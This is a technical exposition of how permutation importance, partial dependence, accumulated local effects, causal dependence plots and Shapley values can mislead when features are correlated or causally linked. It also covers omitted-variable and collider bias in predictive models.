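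A larger sample reduced the error but did not remove it. In a variant of the test, x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub> had coefficients of 0.8, so their correct average rank was 4, with features ranked from least to most important. At high correlations, their average rank fell as the sample grew from 100 to 5,000 observations, but it stayed at 5 or above.

Hooker and Mentch used a smaller example to find the cause. The outcome was x<sub>1</sub> plus a little noise, x<sub>2</sub> had no effect, and the two features had a correlation of 0.9. They generated 200 cases and repeated this 100 times. The cases lay along a diagonal, but shuffling spread the queries across the whole square. Near the data, the forests' predictions correctly depended almost entirely on x<sub>1</sub>. In the empty corners they also varied with x<sub>2</sub>, because some trees grouped those corners with cases from the wrong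 end of the diagonal. Shuffling x<sub>2</sub> therefore changed the predictions and made an irrelevant feature look important. The networks' predictions differed more from one another as the queries moved away from the data, and this variation can also inflate importance.

This does not fully explain the ten-feature test, in which both correlated features affect the outcome and both gained importance. Hooker and Mentch suggest that the two features together carry a strong signal, so trees split on at least one of them more often and track their effects more closely near the edges of the range.

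Networks do not always make this mistake. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) repeated the ten-feature test with different software, and only the forest overrated the pair. Their network was also more accurate, with a test R² of about 0.99, against 0.85 for the forest.

The choice of measure can also matter with real data. Hooker and Mentch trained a random forest to predict hourly bicycle rentals from 14 features. Its built-in permutation measure ranked temperature as important, but temperature ranked low when they shuffled its column and retrained the model before measuring the error. Nobody knows the correct ranking, and part of the gap may be because retraining lets related features stand in for temperature.

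### When a linear model fails too

The linear regression succeeded in the simulation because the outcome was a weighted sum of the features, which data along a diagonal can't confirm. Suppose the true formula also contained the term 5(x<sub>1</sub> − x<sub>2</sub>)². If the two features never differ by more than 0.05 in the data, this term adds at most 0.0125 to any recorded outcome, which noise could easily hide. But at x<sub>1</sub> = 0.9 and x<sub>2</sub> = 0.1, it adds 3.2.

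Borgonovo and colleagues found that an accurate model of Boston house values, built from a standard dataset of 506 records, failed when they shuffled one of its features. The model was a linear regression that also included products of pairs of features, and it was the most accurate of the three they selected, with a test R² of about 0.92. The shuffled feature measures how much land is zoned for large plots. Its permutation importance was about 220, while the variance of the house values was only about 84.

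SHAP, which divides a single prediction among the features, also combines values from different records. One SHAP query returned a prediction of about minus one million dollars for a house worth $8,800. The random forest was less accurate on the test data (R² of about 0.80), but shuffling distorted its importance scores much less. Its predictions are averages of recorded values, so they can't be negative.

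### Plots that hide what a model does

Partial dependence plots can fail even when the model predicts almost perfectly. Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, generated 200 cases with x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub> close to a diagonal and an outcome of x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub>² plus noise. Neural networks reached a cross-validated R² of about 0.97, the highest the noise allows, but over 50 repetitions many of the partial dependence plots were too inaccurate to be useful.

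Someone can also exploit this weakness deliberately. *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2024) shows that changing a model's behaviour outside the data can flatten the plot for a feature such as age, hiding the model's reliance on it, while leaving almost all predictions for real cases unchanged. This manipulation does not require strongly correlated features. In a simulated example where each pair of features had a correlation of only 0.3, about 92% of the original predictions stayed the same.

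This matters in practice because US insurance regulators suggest partial dependence plots for explaining pricing models. A flat plot can't prove that a model ignores a feature. Xin and colleagues recommend adding a separate curve for each case. These curves can expose the manipulation, but only if the plot includes all of them.

### Overlap

Some what-if questions have no answer in the data, whichever model someone uses. Back-door adjustment for a set of background variables Z requires

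P(X = x | Z = z) > 0

for each setting x in the comparison and each z that occurs in the population. Statisticians call this condition *overlap*, or positivity.

Hardt and Recht's first population violates it because no overweight person exercises. Let r be the risk of heart disease that overweight exercisers would have. If someone made everyone overweight, the overall risk would be ½ × r + ½ × 1/3. Unless we know the rule that produced the population, r could be anything from 0 to 1, so the overall risk could be anything from 1/6 to 2/3. More records from this population would not narrow that range, but more records can help when a combination exists in the population and the sample missed it. Otherwise, the user has to restrict the question to combinations that do occur, run an experiment, or rely on outside knowledge such as a law of physics.

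With many features, exact matches are rare, so analysts look for nearby cases instead. Kasahara and colleagues use the *Mahalanobis distance*, which measures how far a query x is from the average training case μ, allowing for the features' covariance matrix Σ:

D² = (x − μ)<sup>T</sup> Σ<sup>−1</sup> (x − μ).

D² gives more weight to distance in directions where the data vary little. The ellipse around the correlated pair in the previous section encloses the points with D² of at most 9.21. The point (1.5, −1.5), which passed the range check, has a D² of 45.

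Kasahara and colleagues trained models to predict ships' annual fuel use and flagged any query farther from the training data than 95% of the training cases were. When they trained on one type of ship and tested on another, they flagged 90% to 100% of the queries, depending on which type they trained on. But when they reduced the speed of dry bulk ships by 20%, they flagged only 10% of the queries using their main set of machine-learning features. The models built on these features predicted almost no change in fuel use, but an engineering formula predicts a large one.

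When the models were retrained with the formula's output in place of the recorded fuel use, the tree-based ones departed only modestly from the formula, mostly at extreme speeds. Extrapolation therefore explained only a small part of the original failure. A short distance also does not guarantee similar cases nearby. If the data form a ring, the point at its centre has a distance of zero but no data near it.

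### Accumulated local effects

Apley proposed *accumulated local effects* as an alternative to partial dependence. The method changes a feature only slightly in each case, so its queries stay close to the data:

1. Divide the feature's range into intervals that contain roughly equal numbers of cases.
2. For each case in an interval, make one prediction with the feature at the upper end of the interval and one with it at the lower end. Leave the other features at their recorded values and take the difference.
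3. Average the differences within each interval.
4. Add up these averages from the lowest interval to the value of interest.

In symbols, the curve for feature j is

A<sub>j</sub>(x) = Σ<sub>k ≤ k(x)</sub> (1/n<sub>k</sub>) Σ<sub>i in interval k</sub> [f(z<sub>k</sub>, x<sub>i,−j</sub>) − f(z<sub>k−1</sub>, x<sub>i,−j</sub>)],

where interval k runs from z<sub>k−1</sub> to z<sub>k</sub> and contains n<sub>k</sub> cases, and k(x) is the interval that contains x. Subtracting a constant then makes the curve average zero over the data.

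Apley's method uses differences between predictions because the simpler method of averaging predictions for cases with x<sub>1</sub> near a given value mixes the effects of the two features. If f = x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub>² and the features are nearly equal, this average is about x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>1</sub>². Subtracting two predictions for the same case at different values of x<sub>1</sub> cancels x<sub>2</sub>² and leaves only the change in x<sub>1</sub>. In the 50 repetitions with neural networks, Apley's curves were close to the true effects every time. With 50 intervals, partial dependence needs 25 times as many predictions as Apley's method.

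The curve combines the effects of small changes made to different cases. A curve for floor area, for example, adds the effect of slightly enlarging small buildings to the effect of slightly enlarging large ones. If the effect of area depends on the other features, the total may not match the effect of turning any particular small building into a large one.

Interactions can also make the two kinds of plot disagree. If f = x<sub>1</sub>x<sub>2</sub> and the features are standard normal with correlation ρ, the partial dependence of x<sub>1</sub> is zero everywhere, while its accumulated local effect is ρ(x<sub>1</sub>² − 1)/2. Apley considers it unclear which is more meaningful and advises against interpreting single-feature curves on their own when interactions are strong.

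### Restricted permutations

*Conditional* permutation importance keeps inputs realistic by replacing a feature's value with a draw from its distribution given the other features. A building's new volume would then be plausible for its floor area. The software package described in *xplainfi* (2026) offers this method. However, analysts rarely know this distribution and have to estimate it.

Borgonovo and colleagues do so by shuffling only the part of a feature that the others can't predict:

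1. Replace each feature's values with normal scores that preserve their order, so that the lowest value gets the lowest score.
2. Predict the chosen feature's score from the scores of the other features, and calculate the residuals.
3. Shuffle the residuals between cases and add them to the predictions.
4. Convert the new scores back to the feature's original scale.

The last step keeps every value within the feature's recorded range. A second version of the method replaces steps 2 and 3 with *knockoffs*, which are artificial copies of the features that preserve the relationships between features.

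Borgonovo and colleagues proved that both versions reproduce the features' joint distribution if the features follow a *Gaussian copula*, meaning that their normal scores follow a multivariate normal distribution. They then tested both on Hooker and Mentch's ten-feature example. Under conditional sampling from the true formula, the importance of x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub> falls from 0.167 to 0.033 when their correlation rises to 0.9. Both methods gave values close to 0.033 with the linear regression and the network, but their results varied more with the forest.

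This test suits the methods because they assume a Gaussian copula, and Hooker and Mentch used one to generate the correlated pair. Real features often don't fit that assumption. Unless the correlation is perfect, a Gaussian copula gives some probability to every combination of area and volume within their ranges, so it would still produce some impossible floor heights. The two versions can also give different results. In the Boston data, the importance of the zoning feature fell from 220 to 0.72 with shuffled residuals, but only to 54 with knockoffs. As an alternative, *xplainfi* includes tree-based samplers that can handle a mixture of numerical and categorical features.

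In *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, Zhu and Apley (2025) argue that conditional sampling understates the importance of correlated features. In a linear model with two normal features whose correlation is ρ, it multiplies the importance of each by 1 − ρ². At a correlation of 0.9, a feature with a coefficient of 1 then scores lower than an independent feature with a coefficient of 0.5 and the same variance (0.19 against 0.25). They instead accumulate local differences along many paths through the data and measure importance by the variance of the resulting curves.

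Such a measure is hard to design. Borgonovo and colleagues built two from accumulated local effects. One was far from the true conditional values in the ten-feature test, while the other gave x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub> the same importance as x<sub>3</sub>, x<sub>4</sub> and x<sub>5</sub>. Whether equal importance is an error depends on the question. Conditional importance measures how much information a feature adds to the others, which is little if the others nearly determine it. Zhu and Apley want to measure how strongly the model's output responds to the feature itself, and by that standard equal importance is correct, because the five coefficients are equal. Neither measure generally gives the effect of changing the feature in the world, because drawing a realistic value for a feature is not the same as intervening on it.

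## Three ways to treat the other inputs when one is changed

Anyone who changes one input to a predictor still has to choose values for the others. They can keep the old values, draw new ones from cases that have the new value of the changed input, or work out how the other inputs would respond to the change. This choice can reverse the sign of the answer, even if the predictor is perfect.

In the formulas below, f is the model, X<sub>j</sub> is the changed feature, x is its new value, and X<sub>−j</sub> are the other features. All three rules average the model's predictions, but over different distributions of X<sub>−j</sub>.

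*Holding the others fixed* gives

E[f(x, X<sub>−j</sub>)],

where the other features have the same distribution whatever x is. Partial dependence estimates this average. Comparing it at two values of x gives the *direct effect* on the prediction, which is the part that doesn't pass through other features. Independent sampling is a cruder version of the same rule. It also stops the other features from responding to x, but it breaks up their relationships with one another as well.

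*Redrawing the others* gives

E[f(x, X<sub>−j</sub>) | X<sub>j</sub> = x],

where the other features take values that usually accompany x. The comparison is then an *association*, as in a seeing question.

*Letting the others respond* gives

E[f(x, X<sub>−j</sub>) | do(X<sub>j</sub> = x)],

where every feature that X<sub>j</sub> affects takes the value that would result, and the rest stay as they were. This gives the *total effect* on the prediction. Only this rule requires knowledge of how the features cause one another.

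### One example under all three rules

Loftus, Bynum and Hansen (2024), in *Causal Dependence Plots*, use an artificial example in which parental income P affects school funding F, and both affect a graduate's starting salary S. Without the noise terms, the equations are

F = 2P³ and S = F − P².

Higher parental income therefore raises salaries by raising school funding, but its direct effect on salaries is negative. As P rises from 0.5 to 1, funding rises from 0.25 to 2 and the salary rises from 0 to 1, in arbitrary units. The table shows how the salary changes under each rule, with the true equation for S as the predictor.

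| Change | Hold the other feature fixed | Redraw it | Let it respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise P from 0.5 to 1 | −0.75 | +1 | +1 |
| Raise F from 0.25 to 2 | +1.75 | +1 | +1.75 |

If someone raises parental income P to 1 and holds school funding F at 0.25, the salary falls from 0 to 0.25 − 1 = −0.75. But in this example higher parental income brings more funding, so F would rise to 2 and the salary to 1. Redrawing F from the schools where P = 1 also gives a salary of 1, because those schools have funding of 2.

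Redrawing the other inputs gives the wrong answer for a change in funding. Funding of 2 usually accompanies parental income (P) of 1, so redrawing raises P from 0.5 to 1 and subtracts 0.75 from the predicted salary for P's direct effect. But giving a school more money doesn't make the parents richer, so P should stay at 0.5 and the salary should rise by the full 1.75.

Only the causal rule gives the total effect in both rows. The other numbers are correct answers to other questions. The −0.75 is the effect of families becoming richer while a government keeps school funding fixed. The +1 in the second row is useful for guessing a graduate's salary from their school's funding, but it would mislead a government deciding whether to raise funding.

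Holding the other features fixed gives the total effect if the changed feature affects none of them, as with F. Redrawing them gives the total effect if the changed feature is associated with them only because it affects them, as with P. A feature in the middle of a causal chain meets neither condition. Suppose that funding also determines a third feature, the number of teachers C = F/2, and that S = F + C − P². Raising F from 0.25 to 2 then changes the salary by 1.75 if P and C stay fixed and by 1.875 if both are redrawn. The total effect is 2.625, because C responds to the change in F and P does not.

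The example also shows that realistic inputs don't guarantee a correct effect. Low parental income with high funding (P = 0.5, F = 2) never occurs in the noise-free data, but a government would create this combination by giving a poor school more money. Redrawing avoids it and gets the effect wrong. The causal rule includes it, although a predictor trained on the existing schools would have to extrapolate.

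### Causal dependence plots

Loftus and colleagues turn the causal rule into a plot that resembles a partial dependence plot. Besides the predictor and a set of records, it requires a structural causal model of the features:

1. Choose a feature and a grid of values for it.
2. For each record and each grid value, use the causal model to work out what all the features would have been if someone had set the chosen feature to that value.
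3. Give these features to the predictor and store its prediction.
4. Join the predictions for each record into a curve, then average the curves.

The result is a *total dependence plot*. Step 2 also requires an estimate of the noise terms behind each record. The causal model doesn't have to include the outcome, and it only has to be right about the chosen feature and the features it affects. It can also include a variable that the predictor doesn't use, so an auditor could check how predictions depend on a protected characteristic through the features it influences, which partial dependence can't show.

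Other versions of the plot isolate particular causal paths. In a *natural direct dependence plot*, the features that respond to the change go back to their recorded values before the prediction. Loftus and colleagues prove that this is the same as a partial dependence plot with a separate curve for each record. Setting X<sub>j</sub> to x may also change the features it affects. After those features are reset, only X<sub>j</sub> differs from the original record, and partial dependence gives the predictor the same input. The predictions therefore match for every record, and so do their averages.

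The proof holds for any causal graph, so a partial dependence plot always shows a direct effect on the model's output. If the other features satisfy the back-door criterion, the direct effect is also the total effect, because none of those features respond to the change. But the proof does not cover effects on the real outcome.

Loftus and colleagues trained a random forest on the salary example. In the true equation, the direct effect of P is −P², so salaries fall as P rises with funding (F) held fixed, but the forest's direct dependence plot rises. The noise term for funding has a standard deviation of 0.2, so at P = 1 a funding level of 0.25 is almost nine standard deviations below the mean, well outside the data. Splits on P probably captured part of the effect of F, since the two rise together.

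The forest's total dependence plot was closer to the truth because raising P and F together keeps the queries near the data. Plots of accumulated local effects and SHAP values looked much like the partial dependence plot and showed only a weak dependence on P. Accumulated local effects also leave out the indirect effect.

Ordinary error checks did not reveal the forest's mistake. Its residuals, the differences between recorded and predicted salaries, showed no trend with P or F. A trend appeared when Loftus and colleagues used the full causal model, including the equation for salary, to plot the residuals under interventions. Analysts with real data rarely know the equation for the outcome, so they usually can't run this check.

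The two effects can also have opposite signs in models of real data. Loftus and colleagues trained a neural network on measurements of proteins and phospholipids in human cells and examined how its prediction for one protein, p44/42, depended on another, PKA. Partial dependence, accumulated local effects and SHAP all showed the prediction falling overall as PKA rose, while the total dependence plot, based on a published causal graph, showed it rising.

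That increase is only as reliable as the graph. In a simulation, Loftus and colleagues obtained misleading plots from a wrong causal model even though the predictor had the right form. They also used an algorithm to infer the graph from breast cancer records, but it couldn't determine the direction of the link between cell size and cell shape. They drew the plots for three possible graphs, and the apparent effect of cell shape on the tumour classification depended on the graph. They suggest showing the range of curves when several graphs are plausible.

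Some features are tied together by definition, such as GDP, population and GDP per capita. Nobody can change one of these while holding the other two fixed, so its direct effect is undefined. A causal model can include the formula that connects them, but the analyst still has to decide which quantities someone would change and which would change as a result.

### Shapley values

The same choice has divided researchers who use Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing a group's payoff among its players. Suppose the players join one at a time, and each receives the amount by which their arrival raises the payoff. A player's *Shapley value* is the average of this amount over all possible orders of arrival. To explain a prediction, analysts treat the features as players and share out the difference between that prediction and the average one. The credit for feature j is

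φ<sub>j</sub> = Σ<sub>K</sub> [|K|! (d − |K| − 1)! / d!] × [v(K ∪ {j}) − v(K)],

where d is the number of features, K runs over every set of features that excludes j, and |K| is the size of the set. The function v(K) is the average prediction when the features in K have their values from the case in question and the others are unknown. SHAP, the best-known version, estimates these credits for machine-learning models.

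A predictor can't run with missing inputs, so the analyst has to fill in the unknown features. For *marginal* Shapley values, the analyst draws them without regard to the known features; for *conditional* values, from cases that match the known features; and for *causal* values, from the distribution that would result from setting the known features. These are the three rules from the start of this section, applied to sets of features.

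In the salary example, suppose half the graduates have P = 0.5 and F = 0.25, and the other half have P = 1 and F = 2. A perfect predictor gives the two groups salaries of 0 and 1, which average 0.5. For a graduate in the richer group, the features' credits therefore add up to 0.5.

| Draws for unknown features | Credit to P | Credit to F |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | −0.375 | +0.875 |
| Conditional | +0.25 | +0.25 |
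| Causal | +0.0625 | +0.4375 |

With marginal draws, fixing P at 1 while F varies over both groups gives an average prediction of 0.125, and fixing F at 2 while P varies gives 1.375. Fixing P therefore lowers the average by 0.375 whether it is fixed first (from 0.5 to 0.125) or second (from 1.375 to 1). With conditional draws, each feature's value implies the other's, so the first feature fixed gets credit for the whole 0.5 increase, and each feature averages 0.25 over the two orders. With causal draws, P gets credit for 0.5 if it is fixed first, because fixing it also leads to the extra funding, and −0.375 if it is fixed second.

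### Marginal draws

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for marginal draws on causal grounds. They distinguish the features of a real object from the numbers that someone enters into a program. A person's real income may affect their real spending, but typing a different income into a form does not alter the number in the spending box. As far as the program is concerned, an intervention on some inputs leaves the rest alone, so

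E[f(X) | do(X<sub>K</sub> = x<sub>K</sub>)] = E[f(x<sub>K</sub>, X<sub>rest</sub>)].

The right-hand side is the marginal average. An analyst can use it knowing only that the inputs determine the output, which is true of any predictor.

Janzing and colleagues support the argument with a model that returns its first input, f(x<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>2</sub>) = x<sub>1</sub>. Both inputs are 0 or 1 with equal probability, and they always match. If both are 1, the prediction is 0.5 above average. Conditional draws give each input a credit of 0.25, although the model never uses x<sub>2</sub>. Marginal draws give the full 0.5 to x<sub>1</sub>. The conditional answer would mislead an auditor who wants to know whether a lender's model uses a particular field.

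Marginal draws produce impossible inputs, as independent sampling does. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, still prefers them and regards extrapolation to such inputs as a practical problem that analysts can at least partly remedy. This seems too optimistic when the data contain no cases near such an input. A simulator or a rule-based program may also have no output for it. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) notes that marginal Shapley values can then be undefined.

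### Conditional draws

In *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) start from the premise that v(K) should approximate the prediction for a case when only the features in K are known. The conditional average is the best approximation by squared error because it uses everything the known features reveal about the others. For example, someone who knows that a graduate's parents have an income of 1 should not assume that the school's funding might equally well be 0.25.

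The original SHAP paper, by Lundberg and Lee, also defined v(K) as a conditional average. This average is hard to compute, so their Kernel SHAP method drew the unknown features as though they were independent of the known ones. Aas and colleagues regard this as an error. One of their corrections gives more weight to training cases whose known features resemble those of the case being explained. Another assumes that the features follow a multivariate normal distribution. A combined method uses the weighting when at most three features are known and the normal distribution otherwise.

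In a simulation with ten dependent, skewed features, the average error was 1.182 for Kernel SHAP and 0.199 for the combined method. TreeSHAP, a faster method for tree-based models, had an error of 1.181. Aas and colleagues then explained the predictions of a mortgage-default model with 28 features, which they sorted into twelve groups. For one customer, the same group of features raised the predicted risk the most according to the combined method and lowered it the most according to Kernel SHAP.

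Janzing and colleagues also ran tests, in which marginal draws performed better. They used linear models, some fitted to smartphone sensor data, and defined the correct credit for a feature as its coefficient times its distance from its average, which in a linear model is exactly the marginal Shapley value. Aas and colleagues likewise measured errors against the exact conditional values. Each test therefore measures how well a method computes the quantity its supporters prefer, and neither can determine which quantity is preferable.

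A more serious objection, raised by Rozenfeld, is that conditional draws treat a correlation as causation in both directions at once. In the salary example, suppose that P causes F and gets credit for everything it brings about. P then gets the whole 0.5 and F gets nothing. If F caused P instead, the credits would be reversed. The conditional values of 0.25 each are the average of these two answers, and Rozenfeld shows that this holds for two features in general.

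This is a good reason not to read conditional values as effects, but Aas and colleagues can reply that their values measure information. In *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, Gnasso (2026) likewise considers marginal draws appropriate for questions about intervening on a model's inputs, and conditional draws for questions about which features carry information about the prediction in real data. A feature that the model ignores can carry such information. In the example from Janzing and colleagues, someone who knows only x<sub>2</sub> can predict the model's output perfectly.

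The practical drawback of conditional draws is that analysts must estimate how the unknown features depend on every possible set of known ones, and ten features have 1,024 such sets. Gnasso developed confidence intervals for an overall measure of conditional importance. In simulations with 500 cases and normally distributed features, his 95% intervals contained the true value 91% to 96% of the time. But the intervals centre on the wrong value if the assumed form of dependence is wrong.

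### Causal draws

*Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) objects that marginal values show only direct effects, so they overlook a root cause that acts through other features. Its main example is a model of daily bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., where season affects temperature and temperature affects rentals. On both 10 October and 3 December 2012, the temperature was about 13 °C, and the model predicted about 6,100 and 6,200 rentals. Marginal values explained both predictions almost entirely by temperature. But in Washington, 13 °C is cool for October and warm for December. Causal values credited both season and temperature, and their explanations for the two days differed.

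Heskes and colleagues also consider a model that does not use one of its features, f(x<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>2</sub>) = βx<sub>2</sub>, where both features average zero and the expected value of x<sub>2</sub> given x<sub>1</sub> is αx<sub>1</sub>. Marginal draws give x<sub>1</sub> no credit, while conditional draws give it αβx<sub>1</sub>/2. Causal draws also give it αβx<sub>1</sub>/2 if x<sub>1</sub> affects x<sub>2</sub>, as season affects temperature. They give it no credit if x<sub>2</sub> affects x<sub>1</sub> or if the two only share a cause, even though the data can be identical in all three cases.

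A complete causal model is seldom available, so Heskes and colleagues require only that the analyst sort the features into groups in causal order and state whether the features within each group are related because they influence one another or because they share a cause. For the bicycle data, the time trend came first, then the season, then the weather. The software estimates the rest from the data, assuming a multivariate normal distribution. The credits will be wrong if the analyst gets the order wrong.

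Even with the right causal order, a causal Shapley value is not the effect of changing a feature. In the salary example, raising P from 0.5 to 1 raises the salary by 1, but P receives a credit of only 0.0625. One reason is that the credit is measured against the average graduate instead of the poorer group. The other is that P is added after F in half of the orders, when funding is already set and only P's negative direct effect remains. Heskes and colleagues can split the credit into a direct part (−0.375) and an indirect part (+0.4375), which is more informative than the combined credit. But a designer or an official who wants to know what a particular change would do should calculate the total effect of that change.

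A variant by Frye and colleagues counts only the orders in which causes come before their effects. It gives the root cause full credit for its indirect effects, so P would receive the whole 0.5. Heskes and colleagues think this can suit events with a clear order in time, but point out that it is sensitive to the assumed order. Suppose a model returns 1 if exactly one of two independent yes-or-no features is present, and 0 otherwise. When it returns 1, each feature receives a credit of 1/4. If the analyst adds an arrow of zero strength from the first feature to the second, the credits under this variant become 0 and 1/2, although the data and the model are unchanged.

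Heskes and colleagues argue partly from psychology, citing evidence that people explain an event by comparing it with what would be normal in the circumstances. They had not tested whether users find causal Shapley values more helpful, and they call for such studies.

### Which version people use

Researchers still disagree about which version is the default. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) describes the marginal version as dominant in recent work and in the most common software. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), published the same month, describes the conditional version as standard.

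Sarpong and Commey's *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a taxonomy from July 2026, treats the choice of version as part of the question. It describes the marginal version as an intervention on the model's inputs and the conditional version as an average over realistic cases, and notes that the two generally agree only if the features are independent. It also covers a version that fills in unknown features from a single reference case, where the result depends on the reference chosen. For the model f = x<sub>1</sub>x<sub>2</sub> and the case (1, 1), a reference of (0, 0) gives each feature a credit of 1/2, while a reference of (1, 0) gives all the credit to x<sub>2</sub>.

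Sarpong and Commey therefore ask researchers to report how they filled in the unknown features, since naming the software is not enough to identify the method. TreeSHAP, for example, offers a marginal option and one that follows the splits in the trees and so reflects some of the dependence between features. According to Gnasso, recent releases use the marginal option by default. Two analysts can report TreeSHAP values for the same model and case and still have measured different things.

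## Why an accurate predictor can get an effect wrong

A predictor can get the size or sign of an effect wrong, depending on which variables it includes, even when it is trained on unlimited data and queried only with ordinary combinations of features. Accuracy scores do not reveal this error, and a model that makes it sometimes scores higher than one that gets the effect right.

### Leaving out a confounder

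Suppose that an outcome Y depends on a feature X and a confounder U,

Y = βX + γU + ε,

where ε is noise unrelated to X and U. The effect of X is β. If nobody recorded U, an analyst can only regress Y on X, and with unlimited data the slope is

Cov(X, Y) / Var(X) = β + γ Cov(X, U) / Var(X) = β + γδ,

where δ is the slope from regressing U on X. The extra term γδ is the *omitted-variable bias*. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) derives the same product for regressions with many variables. Both factors have to be non-zero, so a hidden variable causes bias only if it is related to both the feature and the outcome, as *Relative Bias Under Imperfect Identification in Observational Causal Inference* (2025) stresses. The sample size does not appear in the formula, so more records only make the wrong answer more precise.

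Luque-Fernandez, Schomaker and colleagues (2018), in *Paradoxical Collider Effect in the Analysis of Non-Communicable Disease Epidemiological Data*, simulated 1,000 cases from X = 0.5U + noise and Y = 0.3X + 0.4U + noise, where U and both noise terms had a variance of 1. With δ = 0.5/1.25 = 0.4, omitting the confounder U adds a bias of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, which raises the expected slope from 0.3 to 0.46. Their estimated slope was 0.471 without U in the regression and 0.289 with it.

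The same algebra applies if U is a mediator, but then γδ is the indirect effect of X and the slope of 0.46 is the correct total effect. If U = 0.4X + noise, with suitable variances for X and the noise, all three variables have the same joint distribution as in the simulation. So even an analyst who has recorded U can't tell from the data whether the total effect of X is 0.3 or 0.46.

In the simulated example, adding the confounder also raises R² from 0.19 to 0.28. However, a high R² does not rule out a missing confounder. Suppose a confounder U has a variance of 1, and X and Y each equal U plus independent noise with a variance of 0.01. X has no effect on Y, but it predicts Y with an R² of 0.98 and a regression slope of 0.99.

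Accuracy does limit the bias to some extent. *Long Story Short* (2021) extends the formula to machine-learning models and writes the size of the bias as a product,

|ρ| × C<sub>Y</sub> × C<sub>X</sub> × S.

For an effect that is the same in every case, S is the standard deviation of the part of the outcome that the model doesn't explain, divided by the standard deviation of the part of X that the other features don't explain. C<sub>Y</sub> measures how much of the unexplained outcome the confounder would account for, and C<sub>X</sub> measures how much the confounder would add to a prediction of X. ρ is a correlation between the errors that omitting the confounder causes in the predictions of the outcome and of X. A more accurate model leaves less of the outcome unexplained, and so less room for bias, but C<sub>X</sub> has no upper limit. In the example with an R² of 0.98, S is only 0.14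 and C<sub>Y</sub> is 0.71, but C<sub>X</sub> is 10 because U almost determines X, and the product is 0.99.

### A better predictor with a worse effect

Adding a feature can also turn a correct effect into a wrong one. Suppose that X is random with a variance of 1 and that

Y = X + e and C = X + Y + v,

where e and v are independent noise terms with variances of 1 and 0.01. Raising X by 1 raises Y by 1. In a building, X might be window area, Y energy demand and C yearly running costs, which include both window cleaning and energy.

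A predictor whose only feature is X returns X. Its coefficient of +1 is the true effect, and its R² is 0.5 because half the variance of Y is noise.

Now add C, a collider. Since C − 2X = e + v, the two features together nearly reveal the noise in Y. The best estimate of e is (C − 2X)/1.01, so

E[Y | X, C] = X + (C − 2X)/1.01 ≈ −0.98X + 0.99C.

The remaining error has a variance of about 0.0099, compared with a total variance of 2 for Y, so R² rises to about 0.995. The coefficient on X is now about −0.98. This model predicts Y far better than the first, but changing X in the model while leaving C unchanged gives a predicted effect of almost exactly the right size with the wrong sign.

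Each prediction correctly answers a seeing question, which asks what to expect given the observed inputs. Among buildings with equal running costs, those that spend more on window cleaning have less of the total left for energy. The queries are also typical of the data. If the features average zero, raising X from 0 to 0.5 while C stays at 0 gives an input with a squared Mahalanobis distance of 1.24 from the centre, and more than half of real cases lie farther away.

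The predictor would give the right answer if C changed along with X. Raising X by 1 raises C by 2, which changes the prediction by −0.98 + 2 × 0.99 = 1. But half of that rise in C comes through Y, so the user would already have to know the effect of X on Y to set C correctly.

Luque-Fernandez and colleagues built a medical version, in which one more gram of sodium a day raises systolic blood pressure by 1.05 mmHg. Sodium and blood pressure both raise urinary protein. Their equations imply that, with age already in the model, adding urinary protein changes the sodium coefficient from 1.05 to −0.91 while removing 80% of the remaining error variance. In a simpler simulation, adding a collider (a variable affected by both the exposure and the outcome) changed an estimate from 0.326 to −0.416. It also gave a much lower AIC, a model-comparison score for which lower is better.

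Something similar may explain a puzzle in real records that *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2022) uses as an illustration. Babies of smokers die more often than babies of non-smokers, but among babies with low birth weight, those of smokers die less often. Smoking lowers birth weight, and so do malnutrition and birth defects. A small baby whose mother did not smoke is therefore more likely to have one of these other problems, which may be more dangerous than smoking.

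A collider can have this effect without being a column in the data. If the records include only buildings with the same level of running costs, a predictor with X as its only feature also has a slope of −0.98, and its R² on test cases from the same records is about 0.95. Cinelli and colleagues suspect that this kind of selection explains the finding that men in nineteenth-century Britain and the United States became shorter while childhood nutrition improved. Some of the evidence comes from military and prison records, which cover only men who served or were imprisoned.

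### Back-door adjustment and partial dependence

Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, explain when changing a model's input can represent a change in the world. They start from the fact that partial dependence has the same formula as back-door adjustment, with the model's predictions in place of the conditional expectation. They call this match a curious coincidence. Pearl published the adjustment formula in 1993 to identify causal effects, and Friedman proposed partial dependence in 2001 to visualize complicated models.

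They name three requirements for a causal reading: a model that predicts well, enough knowledge of the causal graph to establish that the other features satisfy the back-door criterion, and a suitable plot, such as partial dependence or separate curves for each case. An accuracy score helps to check only the first. The model with C in the previous example predicts almost perfectly and is easy to plot, but its partial dependence on X slopes downwards because C is an effect of X.

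The outcome of including a feature depends on its role:

| Role of the feature | If the model includes it | If the model omits it |
|---|---|---|
| Confounder | Removes its bias | Leaves omitted-variable bias |
| Mediator | Removes the indirect effect | Keeps the total effect |
| Collider | Creates bias | Creates no bias |
| Cause of the outcome only | Creates no bias, improves precision | Creates no bias |
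| Cause of the changed feature only | Can amplify bias from a hidden confounder | Leaves that bias as it was |

With unlimited data, adding a feature never makes the best possible predictor less accurate. So someone who selects features by accuracy alone will tend to include every feature in the table that adds information, whether it helps or harms the effect estimate.

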